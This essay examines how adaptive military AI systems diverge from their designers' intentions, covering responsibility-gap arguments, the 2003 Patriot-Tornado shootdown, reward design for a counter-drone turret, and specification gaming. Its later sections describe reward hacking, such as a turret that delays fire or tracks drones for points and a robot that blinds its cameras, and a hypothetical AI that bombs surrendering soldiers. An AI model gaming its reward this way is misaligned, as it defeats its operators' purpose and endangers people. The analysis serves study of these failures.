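# Adaptive military AI: how faithfully machines carry out their designers' intentions, and why they act in unforeseen ways

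## How an intention becomes machine behaviour

An adaptive military system is a weapon, vehicle or command program that learns at least part of its behaviour, either before use, during use or both. In older military automation, engineers specify in advance how the machine responds to each kind of signal. Armed forces now use both kinds, sometimes combined in one machine. For either kind, fidelity is how closely the system's behaviour matches the intention behind it. Fidelity is harder to judge when a system learns, because no person wrote the rules it learns.

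Adaptive systems overlap with autonomous weapon systems but are not the same. The US Department of Defense, in a directive quoted by Sari (2026), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition does not require the weapon to learn. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, includes landmines in the category and explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that such weapons may use machine learning but need not. Conversely, a program that learns to sort drone video for an analyst is adaptive but does not engage targets.

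The commander of a military base that has to defend itself against small drones would want its defences to shoot down hostile drones and spare everything else: friendly drones, a medical helicopter, an airliner on approach, a hobbyist's quadcopter that has strayed over the fence, and birds. The Pentagon wants counter-drone weapons sooner than its procedures allow. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the department's long approval process for buying and fielding them.

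### The controller and its cycle

The base's defences need a controller, the hardware and software that directs a vehicle, gun or other device in place of a human operator. Engineers call the equipment under control the plant, and a device the controller uses to move it an actuator. *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016) gives the example of an electric motor that pivots a gun turret when the turret's software signals it. At the base, the plant is the turret and its gun, and the actuators are the motors and the firing mechanism. The controller is a computer with its program, though a soldier with a joystick could direct the same turret.

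The controller works in a loop that roboticists call sense-think-act. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes how sensors collect information from the surroundings, control software processes it, and the machine acts on the result without further human intervention. Suppose the radar detects an object 1,200 metres away, moving at 25 metres a second. The software compares the object's radar return and camera image with stored data on drones and produces a match score. If the score meets the condition for firing, the motors turn the turret and the gun fires. The radar then scans again, and the new reading depends partly on the shot. "Think" is shorthand here, and so is "decide", which means only that the computer initiates the action according to its programming, without a command from the operator.

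Automating an engagement is not new. The Phalanx, a gun system that defends US warships at close range, entered service in 1980. According to Sari, it searches for targets, evaluates threats, fires, and checks whether the target was destroyed, all without operator input during the engagement.

### Written rules and learned rules

An engineer could write one line of code that makes the turret fire if the match exceeds 95%. Anyone who can read the program can understand that line, argue about it and change 95 to 99. The ICRC's 2019 report describes many existing air-defence systems in similar terms. Sensors detect an incoming object, and the program triggers the weapon if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges. The engineers fixed that rule at the design stage.

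A learning program gets its rule through training. Developers supply data or a score, and a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers (in a neural network, its weights) until the outputs fit the data or the score rises. Like the hand-written program, the finished program turns sensor readings into actions. But it contains no line about drones being small and slow, and the developers cannot simply look up which features of the examples its output depends on.

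According to the ICRC, robots in use around 2019, including self-driving cars, generally combined the two approaches, using written rules for decisions and control and machine learning for vision. If the turret has the same design, the 95% rule is less transparent than it looked, because a person wrote the threshold but a trained network produces the match score. The ICRC raises this problem with a car whose software labels an object "94% pedestrian", and questions what can be concluded about reliability from such a figure. A high match with "drone" also doesn't show whose drone it is.

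In supervised learning, people label examples with the right answer, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the program's answers agree with the labels as closely as possible. For $n$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average error small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the program with those weights and $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. At the base, each $x_i$ might be a radar track with a camera image, and each $y_i$ either "hostile drone" or "something else". The formula includes the labels but not what the labellers meant by them. *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* notes that training of this kind is inductive and therefore prone to error, because the situations a system meets in use will always differ in some way from its examples.

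Reinforcement learning uses no labelled answers. Developers write a reward function, the numerical score that the system learns to maximise, and let the program try out actions, usually in a simulation. Actions that lead to a higher total become more frequent. The turret might score 10 points for each hostile drone it brings down, lose 1 for each burst it fires and lose 1,000 for hitting anything else. Training raises the expected sum of these points over a whole simulated attack, so holding fire now can earn more points ten seconds later. The ICRC compares the process to a drop of water landing on an unknown mountain. An observer can tell that it will reach the lake below, but not by which route, and the route matters a great deal when the system controls a gun. The ICRC also calls the way such an algorithm learns and then performs its task "entirely unpredictable", which is stronger than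 the comparison supports, since the observer can predict where the drop will end up.

Both methods can stop before the system goes into use. Under offline learning, developers finish training, freeze the weights, test the fixed program and install it. If it performs badly, they can train a new version on new data, but each version stays fixed while in use. The ICRC's 2019 report found that training and use are usually kept separate in civilian applications, because combining them leads to more errors and failures. A frozen program can still respond flexibly without learning in the field, which the ICRC calls adaptability. For example, a vehicle with fixed weights can plan a route around a fallen tree because the ability to plan routes was already in the program.

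In online learning, also called in situ learning, the weights keep changing while the system is in use. If the turret's program learns from every confirmed kill, then by Friday it differs from Monday's version and nobody has tested it. How it differs depends on what flew past in between, including whatever an enemy chose to send. As a warning, the ICRC cites a civilian chatbot that was soon producing extremist statements.

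### From the wish to the shot

Several groups of people act as "the programmer" of such a system. A procurement office sets the requirements for the base's defences. Software engineers write the code around the learned parts. Someone chooses the recordings and has staff label them. A training team runs the learning procedure and decides when the result is good enough. On the night, a commander orders the system into action.

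Designer intent is what the people who specify, build and train a system want it to do, including what they would want in cases they did not consider. Commander's intent is the purpose and limits that a commander sets for a mission, within which subordinates choose the means. The two can differ even when no one has been careless. For example, the designers may have pictured a base in an empty desert, while the commander's base is beside a town.

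Nobody in this chain understands all of it. The German research institute GIGA describes programmers who cannot predict how a learning algorithm will change in deployment, commanders who do not understand the system's internal processes, and manufacturers who may know little about the conditions of use. *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* argues that when a machine makes choices that the law regulates, control over those choices passes from the traditional decision-makers to the people who develop and deploy the machine. The ICRC's 2025 paper nevertheless maintains that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful, whatever technical tasks the machine performs.

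Some of the code may now have no human author. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon guidance in force since September 2026 holds developers fully accountable for code they generate or modify with AI. It classes such code as unverified input and requires a human to approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to safety or security. These rules do not ensure that the reviewer understands what the procurement office wanted.

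An intention passes through these hands in roughly the following order.

| Step | What happens | At the base |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Designers and commander want a certain result, partly unspoken | Hostile drones down, everything else unharmed |
| Specification | Engineers write the wish as a rule, target definition, reward or instruction | "Small aircraft within 2 km, no friendly identification signal" |
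| Training | Developers fit the program to data or to a reward | Thousands of labelled radar tracks, or simulated attacks |
| Order | A commander sets the task, area, hours and mode | "Automatic fire, northern sector, 22:00 to 04:00" |
| Use | The controller acts on whatever its sensors pick up | A friendly drone with a broken transmitter flies in from the north |
| Further learning | Developers retrain the program, or it adjusts itself | Last month's false alarms become new examples |

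Each step works from the output of the earlier steps, which seldom includes the original intention. The training procedure, for example, has labels or a reward, but not the reason why the gun must never fire towards the town. A system can therefore meet its specification exactly and still have low fidelity. If it shoots down the friendly drone with the broken transmitter, it has followed the specification, which describes that drone as a target, but has done something nobody wanted. A purely hand-written controller has no training step but can fail in the same way.

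### What "unforeseen" can mean

People sometimes call an action unforeseen when they mean only that nobody listed it in advance, which is true of most of what a capable controller does. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the example of an air-to-air missile whose software works out the quickest and most energy-efficient approach to its target. No engineer listed that flight path. They say the main advantage of such software is that it can cope with situations its designers could not foresee, and that this need not make its behaviour unpredictable. They quote a British definition of autonomy which says that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable, although individual actions may not be.

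The claim that nobody could have predicted the action, however hard they looked, is much stronger, and whether it holds depends largely on what they were trying to predict. The ICRC distinguishes between knowing how a system works and knowing the outcome of using it. A soldier who lays a landmine knows that enough weight will set it off, but cannot know who will step on it or when. ICRC (2026) extends the point to autonomous weapons in general. They strike based on sensor input and a generalised target profile, so the user cannot determine the particular target in advance.

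Learning also makes the process harder to understand. Still, a trained program that no longer changes and has no random element always gives the same output for the same input, so calling it "unpredictable in principle" is an overstatement. Engineers could have discovered a fatal response beforehand by testing the input that caused it, but, as the ICRC observes, no amount of testing can cover every possible input. A program that keeps learning during use comes closer to being unpredictable in principle, because its later versions depend on events that have not happened yet.

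Behaviour described as "unforeseen" is sometimes predictable but unwanted. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. If a system follows a written rule to fire at anything within a certain range of speeds and trajectories, it will also fire at a friendly aircraft within that range. Nobody would want that shot, but anyone who knew the rule and the flight plan could have predicted it.

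A surprising action can also serve the intention. Suppose the turret, in its first real attack, passes over the nearest drone and holds fire for four seconds. The crew cannot tell whether this is a clever tactic or a malfunction, so they reach for the override. Then two drones cross, one burst brings both down, and the wreckage lands on empty ground. Nobody had listed that tactic, and perhaps nobody would have predicted it, but it is what the commander wanted.

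### What armed forces field now

Most autonomous weapons in service operate under much tighter limits than the term suggests. The ICRC's 2025 paper lists mines, sensor-fused munitions, certain loitering munitions (which wait over an area before they attack), close-in defences such as Phalanx, and active protection systems, which shield vehicles from incoming projectiles. Mines aside, militaries generally use these weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The base's turret would fit this description, except that there is a civilian, the hobbyist, beyond the fence.

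Machine learning came later. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed 381 military systems with some autonomous function and still described machine learning in weapons as experimental. They thought it unlikely to enter deployed systems soon unless engineers solved some of the problems of verifying it. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues write that AI is already part of a growing number of deployed weapon systems, and they class 14 of their 26 examples as deployed.

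That list draws on public data from 2019 to 2024 and mixes weapons with software that supports commanders, such as the American Project Maven. The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, only "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting. Two entries resemble the base's turret. The Abzats is a Russian anti-drone vehicle that Simmons-Edler and colleagues class as deployed, and LOCUST is an American counter-drone laser at the demonstration stage. The list shows that learned components are in use outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about how many of them choose targets.

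A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to a June 2026 report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This is consistent with Phalanx, which selects targets without operator input, if the official meant only learning software and Phalanx runs on written rules. The same report covers a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure, which describes a future move to systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), testing has not kept up with adoption, and the battlefield has in practice become the testing ground.

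It is harder to establish whether any fielded weapon learns while in use. The list by Simmons-Edler and colleagues gives each system's developer, country, purpose and status, but not when or how it learns. They warn that performance can worsen over time after deployment, but this is not evidence of learning in use, because a program that no longer learns can also get worse, for instance when the enemy changes the shape of its drones. They also mention repeated tuning to the narrow context in which a system is deployed, which sounds like retraining between versions.

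Military developers probably usually keep training separate from use, though this is an inference from engineering practice. Civilian developers mostly did so when the ICRC looked in 2019, and Boulanin and Verbruggen considered systems that keep learning during use especially hard to verify. None of the 26 entries documents a weapon that changes its own targeting model in service, but this is weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because armed forces and manufacturers publish so little. Boulanin and Verbruggen had trouble confirming basic facts about many of the systems they surveyed.

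## Does a machine that follows its program carry out its programmer's will?

A weapon's computer only runs its program, even if the weapon keeps learning in service. Some writers infer that everything the weapon does is ultimately the act of the people who built and deployed it. Others think a program that learns can produce actions for which nobody is responsible.

Suppose the base's turret shoots down the friendly drone with the broken transmitter, and an officer tells the inquiry that the machine only followed its program. He could mean that the program ran as written, with no failed chip and no motor moving without a command. He could also mean that the program's rules matched what its designers wanted, or that the designers' intention called for this outcome. The program did run as written, but nobody wanted that drone destroyed. Whether the rules matched the designers' intention is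 debatable, because the target definition makes no allowance for transmitters that fail.

None of these claims guarantees the others. If a motor had jammed, the turret would not have carried out its program, but the friendly drone would have survived, as everyone wished. A program that expresses the intention well can still produce a bad result, as when an enemy drone gets through by broadcasting a stolen friendly signal.

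### The case for human authorship

In *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, the legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that people remain the source of what a weapon does, however sophisticated its software. He starts from the fact that a computer only executes its program, even when people say it "decides".

McFarland thinks that learning complicates this picture without overturning it. The developer no longer writes the behaviour directly, but writes a program that will arrive at it. This adds a layer of abstraction between the person and the action, but the developer still writes the program to pursue a goal, so even behaviour that nobody foresaw originates with people. The law cannot attribute the behaviour to the machine instead, because machines are not subjects of international humanitarian law (the rules that govern conduct in war), and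 McFarland sees only a remote possibility that they will become so.

The turret's four-second pause fits this account well. Someone set the score at 10 points for each hostile drone brought down and minus 1 for each burst, so bringing down two drones earns 19 points with one burst and 18 with two. Someone else wrote the procedure that raises the score. Those choices explain why waiting could earn a higher score, even though no engineer typed an instruction to wait.

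This shows where the behaviour came from, but not that anyone intended it. A misprint, for example, originates with the typesetter but expresses nobody's meaning. Even "the program ran as written" describes a learning system poorly, because nobody wrote the weights. The developer wanted a safe base, but training raised a score, which can leave out much of what the developer wanted.

*What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) describes such weapons as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions. That description fits the turret's 95% rule, because an engineer decided that the gun should fire above 95%. It fits the match score less well, because no programmer decided that a particular smudge on the radar was 96% like a drone.

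A decision written into software is more general than one made on the spot, comes earlier and rests on less information, and McFarland does not claim that the two are the same. A gunner with a joystick decides about one drone, using current information from the radar and the radio. The engineers decided perhaps three years ago about all small aircraft within 2 km, without knowing that the base would be beside a town or that this transmitter would fail. Because they lacked these details, they had to write the software for a whole class of objects, so nobody formed an intention about this particular drone.

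He also concedes that the causal link between a human decision and the machine's action may weaken. He cites a compendium on uncrewed vehicles by Anthony Finn and Steve Scheding, who write that a system's state becomes harder to predict as its autonomy increases. He suggests that the existing law of war may be limited in how well it can regulate soldiers' changed relationship to such weapons. A weakened link still connects the action to a human decision, so the concession doesn't refute his claim about origins. Blame is harder to settle, because people normally blame someone for a particular act, and here the human decision concerned only a type of act.

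### Control passes to the surroundings

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that building a learning machine does not make people responsible for what it does. On his account, a person is responsible only for what she controls, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by setting out what the machine will do. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody who knows how to use a candle expects it to explode.

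Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that changes with experience. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses and stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. It steers by comparing new pictures with stored ones, but eventually falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after landing. In another of his cases, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The makers might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but they could not have predicted this delay.

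Both defences assume that the program ran as written. The lift even fulfils its makers' intention fairly well, since they wanted short waits overall and will probably get them, but nobody chose the outcome for this passenger.

Matthias describes a gradual change in the programmer's job. A coder writes every instruction and can explain and correct it. The developer of a learning machine is more like the creator of a "software organism", who loses influence over the machine to its environment. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use will make mistakes, and its creator has to permit them because it cannot improve without them.

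How much of this applies to a weapon depends on when the weapon learns. Matthias thought that reinforcement learning removes the separation between training and use, and this was one of his main reasons for saying that nobody can fully check such a system. That reason doesn't apply if the turret learns offline, because its makers can test the same program that will control the gun. They may miss a case in which the program makes a fatal error, but the program won't change during use. If the turret adjusts itself after every confirmed kill, Matthias's argument applies in full.

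He also holds that society cannot do without learning machines, which is easier to accept for lifts and cancer diagnosis than for a gun that a crew could operate by hand. In a footnote, he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers. This concession is important because selling, buying and switching on a learning machine are all ordinary human acts, whose risks people can weigh even when they cannot predict what the machine will do next.

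### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that the gap is a reason not to use certain weapons at all. He holds that respect for an enemy as a person requires that someone can answer for killing him. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes this the typical result.

He imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. He rules out a targeting error or confusion in the orders. The AI had assessed the situation correctly and bombed them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He asks whom a court should try.

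The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sent it into battle took on the risk. Sparrow puts more weight on the fact that a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. If the weapon's autonomy amounts to no more than unpredictability, Sparrow accepts that its commander is responsible, just as an artillery officer answers for shells that land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and he thinks it would be unfair to hold the commander responsible. Nobody can punish the machine itself, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon wrongs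 either the people it kills or the officer who takes the blame.

The story assumes the conclusion it is meant to support. A program that weighs prisoners' lives against the cost of guards most likely got its measure of cost from developers who forgot to give surrender any weight. In that case the program ran as written but failed to express what they wanted, which is a serious failure but an explainable one. The fact that orders leave the action open doesn't show much either. When the turret is ordered to cover the northern sector, its weights and sensor readings determine which objects it fires at.

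Sparrow's argument applies only to a machine whose ends are its own, and he does not claim that such a machine exists. He writes that autonomous weapons in service in 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. By that standard, a turret with frozen weights is probably a kind of artillery, and its commander is responsible for its firing on the friendly drone.

### Agent or tool

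Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks there is no responsibility gap. If the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and it may also have rights, so reprogramming it or switching it off could be a serious wrong. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people in the causal chain, to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure.

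Robillard's journal article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that the other side is incoherent in imagining a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow had already given an example of that combination, the child soldier. A child with a rifle makes real choices that the adults who sent him do not control, yet he is too young to bear full responsibility for them. If children can be in this position, the idea is coherent. Whether any machine resembles a child in the relevant way is a separate question, and Robillard has the stronger argument about current weapons, because nothing in the turret's training suggests that it has goals of its own.

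Robillard reaches this result while granting that a weapon's output may not match the intentions of the individuals who contributed to it. He blames the mismatch on the blind spots of collective work, and regards the software as morally no different from an office full of clerks who follow the same procedures. Offices do produce decisions that no single clerk intended. But an investigator can ask the clerks which rule they thought they were applying, while with a trained network there may be no such rule to recover.

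A reader commenting on Robillard's essay argues that some people program the weapon to learn and others program it to fire on the basis of what it has learned. The chain of contributors becomes so long that it may be impossible in practice to say whom to judge, even if somebody is responsible in principle. Robillard's dilemma rules out holding the machine responsible, but it is still necessary to determine which people are, partly by finding out what caused the shot.

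Sparrow's later paper *Robots and respect* treats the same division as decisive for a different objection, that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. The strongest form of that objection requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the people who order the robot into action do the killing and the robot is only their means, the paper says, the objection depends on conventions about what counts as respect.

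### Limited agency, undiminished responsibility

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy. A machine acts autonomously when nobody oversees its decisions as it makes them. To have autonomy, it would need to reflect on its own principles, reject them and write new ones. He argues that even the most complex learning weapon cannot do this, so it can only imitate a moral agent, and responsibility stays with people.

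Bellaby thinks this leaves people in an uncomfortable position, because they lose control of particular decisions but remain fully responsible for them. A programmer would need perfect knowledge to write out the right response to every battlefield situation. A learning program can extrapolate from its examples instead, but its guesses get worse the more a situation differs from them.

Bellaby distributes that responsibility using tests familiar from law and the professions: whether a person had a duty of care, what they knew or should have known, and how far they were causally involved. Programmers who have worked diligently always keep some responsibility, but only a low level. Commanders and senior policymakers carry the most, because they have a duty to know what their weapons do and because the weapons are not used unless they decide to use them. The soldier who presses the launch button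 is causally insignificant in his view, which seems too lenient if that soldier can see that something is wrong and has time to stop it. The shares need not add up to a whole, since several people can each be fully responsible for the same death.

At one point Bellaby calls the autonomous weapon an object of its operator's will because it can act only within the constraints people have given it. That reason is too weak, because ruling out some actions doesn't make the remaining ones the operator's will. If engineers fit mechanical stops that prevent the gun from pointing at the town, they carry out their intention about the town, but they don't determine which of the objects to the north the turret will select. Bellaby's argument does establish that the weapon's limited agency gives nobody an excuse. It also leaves him close to Sparrow, since he accepts that politicians and officers would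 face punishment for decisions they had no direct part in, and he treats this as a reason to keep people in the decision.

Some philosophers try to make that burden fair by having people take it on voluntarily. They call this a moral gambit: those who design, develop or deploy an unpredictable weapon accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including what nobody foresaw. These people must know the risks and be free to refuse, and rank alone does not oblige them to accept. The philosophers permit the gambit only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill, because otherwise people would be gambling with others' lives. A turret meant for drones might qualify by its purpose, but it could still kill the crew of the medical helicopter.

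The gambit provides a person who has agreed to be accountable if the program fails to express the intention or the outcome is wrong. That is useful to the destroyed drone's owners, and more so to a dead pilot's family, but it does not show whether either failure will occur or give that person control over the outcome. If responsibility has to be voluntary, a commander who switches the turret on without accepting the gambit also seems to escape responsibility, unless deploying the weapon already makes him responsible, in which case his acceptance adds little.

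### Control and blame without foresight

Writing a program does not by itself give anyone control over what it does, because control requires some way of changing the result. The engineers who finished their work three years ago cannot alter tonight's shot. The commander wrote none of the software, yet he can leave the gun off, confine it to one sector or forbid automatic fire while friendly drones are in the air. He therefore controls whether the turret fires at all and roughly where, but not which object it selects, unless the crew has time to use the override. In a system of this kind, the people who wrote the software and the people with the most control over its use are usually different.

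Nor does blame require anyone to foresee the particular shot. Suppose trials show that the turret wrongly fires on one in every 1,000 friendly aircraft that pass, and that 2,000 pass in a month. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful shot in that month is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

Anyone who has read the trial report and knows the traffic can work out that there will probably be one such aircraft, though nobody can say which it will be. Matthias dismisses figures of this sort. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not rule out errors, and so does not help answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the figure cannot show who chose to strand the executive, because nobody did. But a commander who switches the turret on chooses to run a risk, and he can judge its size from the figure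 if conditions that month resemble those in the trials. He would badly misjudge it if a whole batch of friendly drones had the same faulty transmitter, because the errors would then happen together.

Blame therefore depends a good deal on who knew what. If the makers found in trials that the turret treats silent friendly drones as hostile and left this out of the manual, most of the blame falls on them. If they printed the warning and the commander chose automatic fire anyway, on a night when friendly drones were flying, his only excuse is that he did not know which drone the gun would hit. If no reasonable programme of trials would have revealed the fault, the shot was an accident in Robillard's sense, and nobody is to blame for it, although the armed forces may still owe the owner an explanation and a replacement drone.

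A turret that adjusts itself after every kill weakens the commander's position further, because the trial report describes a program the gun no longer runs. The report's figure may be the best he has, but if he knows the turret has been learning, he also knows the figure is out of date.

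## Writing the intention down as a rule or a reward

A specification is narrower than the intention behind it. Designers can include only what occurs to them and what the machine can measure. They leave the rest to common sense, which a computer lacks.

### The Tornado and the Patriot

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army battery in Kuwait fired a Patriot surface-to-air missile at a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. The battery's radar display had shown an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at the battery.

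The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the RAF's inquiry, attributes the mistake partly to the criteria programmed into the Patriot computer. The system recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

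Like the base's friendly drone with the broken transmitter, the Tornado did not answer the query, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

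Accounts of the accident differ in emphasis. The trade publication FlightGlobal says the battery misclassified the aircraft because it was isolated, with part of its communications equipment still on its way to the Gulf. The inquiry treats the isolation as a separate factor that deprived the crew of a wider picture of the airspace, which might have shown them the aircraft was friendly. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame, and listed both the wide criteria and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

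The crew complied with those rules, and nothing in the official summary suggests that the computer misapplied its criteria. The lesson, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, is that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. The system failed to carry out its designers' intention even though no learning was involved, because flying like some anti-radiation missile and not answering was a poor test of whether an object was an attacking Iraqi missile.

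The criteria were probably broad because a battery that recognises only the missiles Iraq is known to own cannot defend against one that Iraq has bought secretly. Whoever sets the criteria has to weigh the risk of missing a missile against the risk of killing a friendly crew, even if they never write that comparison down.

### The frame problem

A machine might avoid such accidents by considering the consequences before it fires. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would permit an attack only if the evidence satisfied a long list of conditions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, objects that Arkin takes the hardest step for granted. Before the software can check the consequences of a shot, it has to work out which facts are relevant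 to them, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem.

He explains it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and destroys both the robot and the battery. Its engineers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. It works out that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is still deducing when the bomb goes off. A third robot can separate relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off.

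Klincewicz concludes that a weapon built this way would either consider everything and do nothing, or stop early and act rashly. The Patriot computer resembles the first robot. Its criteria did not cover a friendly aircraft with a dead transmitter coming down to land nearby, and it could not identify that possibility itself.

He adds a problem of representation. Dennett gives his robots a symbol for the wagon and assumes that it refers to the right object. A weapon, however, needs a measurable stand-in for "friendly" or "civilian". For the Patriot, that stand-in included a reply to the IFF query, so a power failure on the aircraft made a friend look like an enemy.

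The dilemma is weaker for machines that do not deduce consequences from symbols. Klincewicz accepts that networks that work by statistical association might escape it, though in 2015 he considered cognitively sophisticated programs of that kind still only a promise. Neural networks have since become far more capable, and a trained network does not freeze as Dennett's robots do, because it computes its answer in a fixed number of steps. But what it treats as relevant depends on what affected its score or labels in training, so the designers still face a version of the frame problem when they decide what to reward.

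### The price of a wrong shot

A reward makes the designers' trade-offs explicit. Suppose the developers of the base's turret give it 1 point for a correct shot, take away $c$ points for a wrong one, and give it nothing for holding fire. If the probability that the target is hostile is $p$, firing earns more on average than waiting when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

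With $c = 10$, the turret should fire when the probability is above about 0.91, and with $c = 100$, above about 0.99. An engineer who writes "fire above 95%" by hand has in effect set $c$ at 19, judging one wrong shot to be as bad as 19 correct shots are good, perhaps without having thought about it in those terms.

The calculation assumes that $p$ is a real probability. If the network's match score is 0.99 but only 90% of such targets turn out to be hostile, a turret with $c = 100$ loses an average of 9.1 points each time it fires at one.

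A single $c$ also penalizes all mistakes equally. The commander may not mind much about hitting a bird but would do almost anything to avoid hitting the medical helicopter. Suppose the reward subtracts 100 points for hitting the helicopter, when a penalty of 10,000 would reflect the commander's priorities. If the turret estimates a 99.5% chance that the target is a hostile drone and a 0.5% chance that it is the helicopter, firing has an expected gain of about half a point. With the commander's penalty, the same shot has an expected loss of about 49 points.

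The reward has also left out the cost of doing nothing. If a hostile drone that the turret leaves alone always gets through and costs $m$ points, the turret should fire when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c+m}.$$

With $c$ and $m$ both at 100, the threshold falls from 0.99 to just under 0.5. This helps to explain why a battery crew who believe a missile is coming straight at them might accept broad criteria, since they would be among those killed if they wrongly held fire.

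### Points for the wrong thing

The threshold formula covers one decision at a time, but reinforcement learning raises the total reward over a whole attack, which gives the turret other ways to score. Suppose six drones approach, and hitting the leader at 1,500 metres would make the others turn back. That shot earns 1 point. If the turret waits until all six are close, it can shoot down five before the sixth reaches the fuel store, earning 5 points. The commander would much prefer the early shot, but the reward counts correct shots and leaves out the fuel store. Waiting also gives the sensors a clearer view, so the crew could easily mistake the delay for caution.

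The developers could subtract 20 points for every drone that gets through. The late ambush would then score minus 15, and the early shot would score higher. But this penalty is also the $m$ in the second formula. With $c = 100$ and $m = 20$, the firing threshold drops from 0.99 to about 0.83, so the penalty that stops the turret from waiting also makes it more likely to fire at doubtful targets.

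Developers often add small rewards for useful intermediate steps, and these can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple environment in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward $M$ but is followed by a long time in an ordinary state. If the developers also give $M/20$ for being at an intermediate stage, the policy with the highest average reward stays at that stage forever. If the turret earned a tenth of a point for each second of steady tracking, following a drone for a minute would earn 6 points, compared with 1 for shooting it down.

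Researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies its specification as written but defeats the purpose, or reward hacking when the specification is a reward. In a well-known example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, repeated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its cameras. "Gaming" need not imply a wish to cheat, since training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

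The same paper cites a classification by Alexander Pan and colleagues of the errors that make gaming possible. In misweighting, the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights, such as 100 points for a helicopter that should count for 10,000. In an ontological error, the reward measures the wrong thing, for instance by treating "no IFF reply" as "hostile". In a scope error, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a turret might lose points for debris that falls inside the fence but not for debris that falls on the town.

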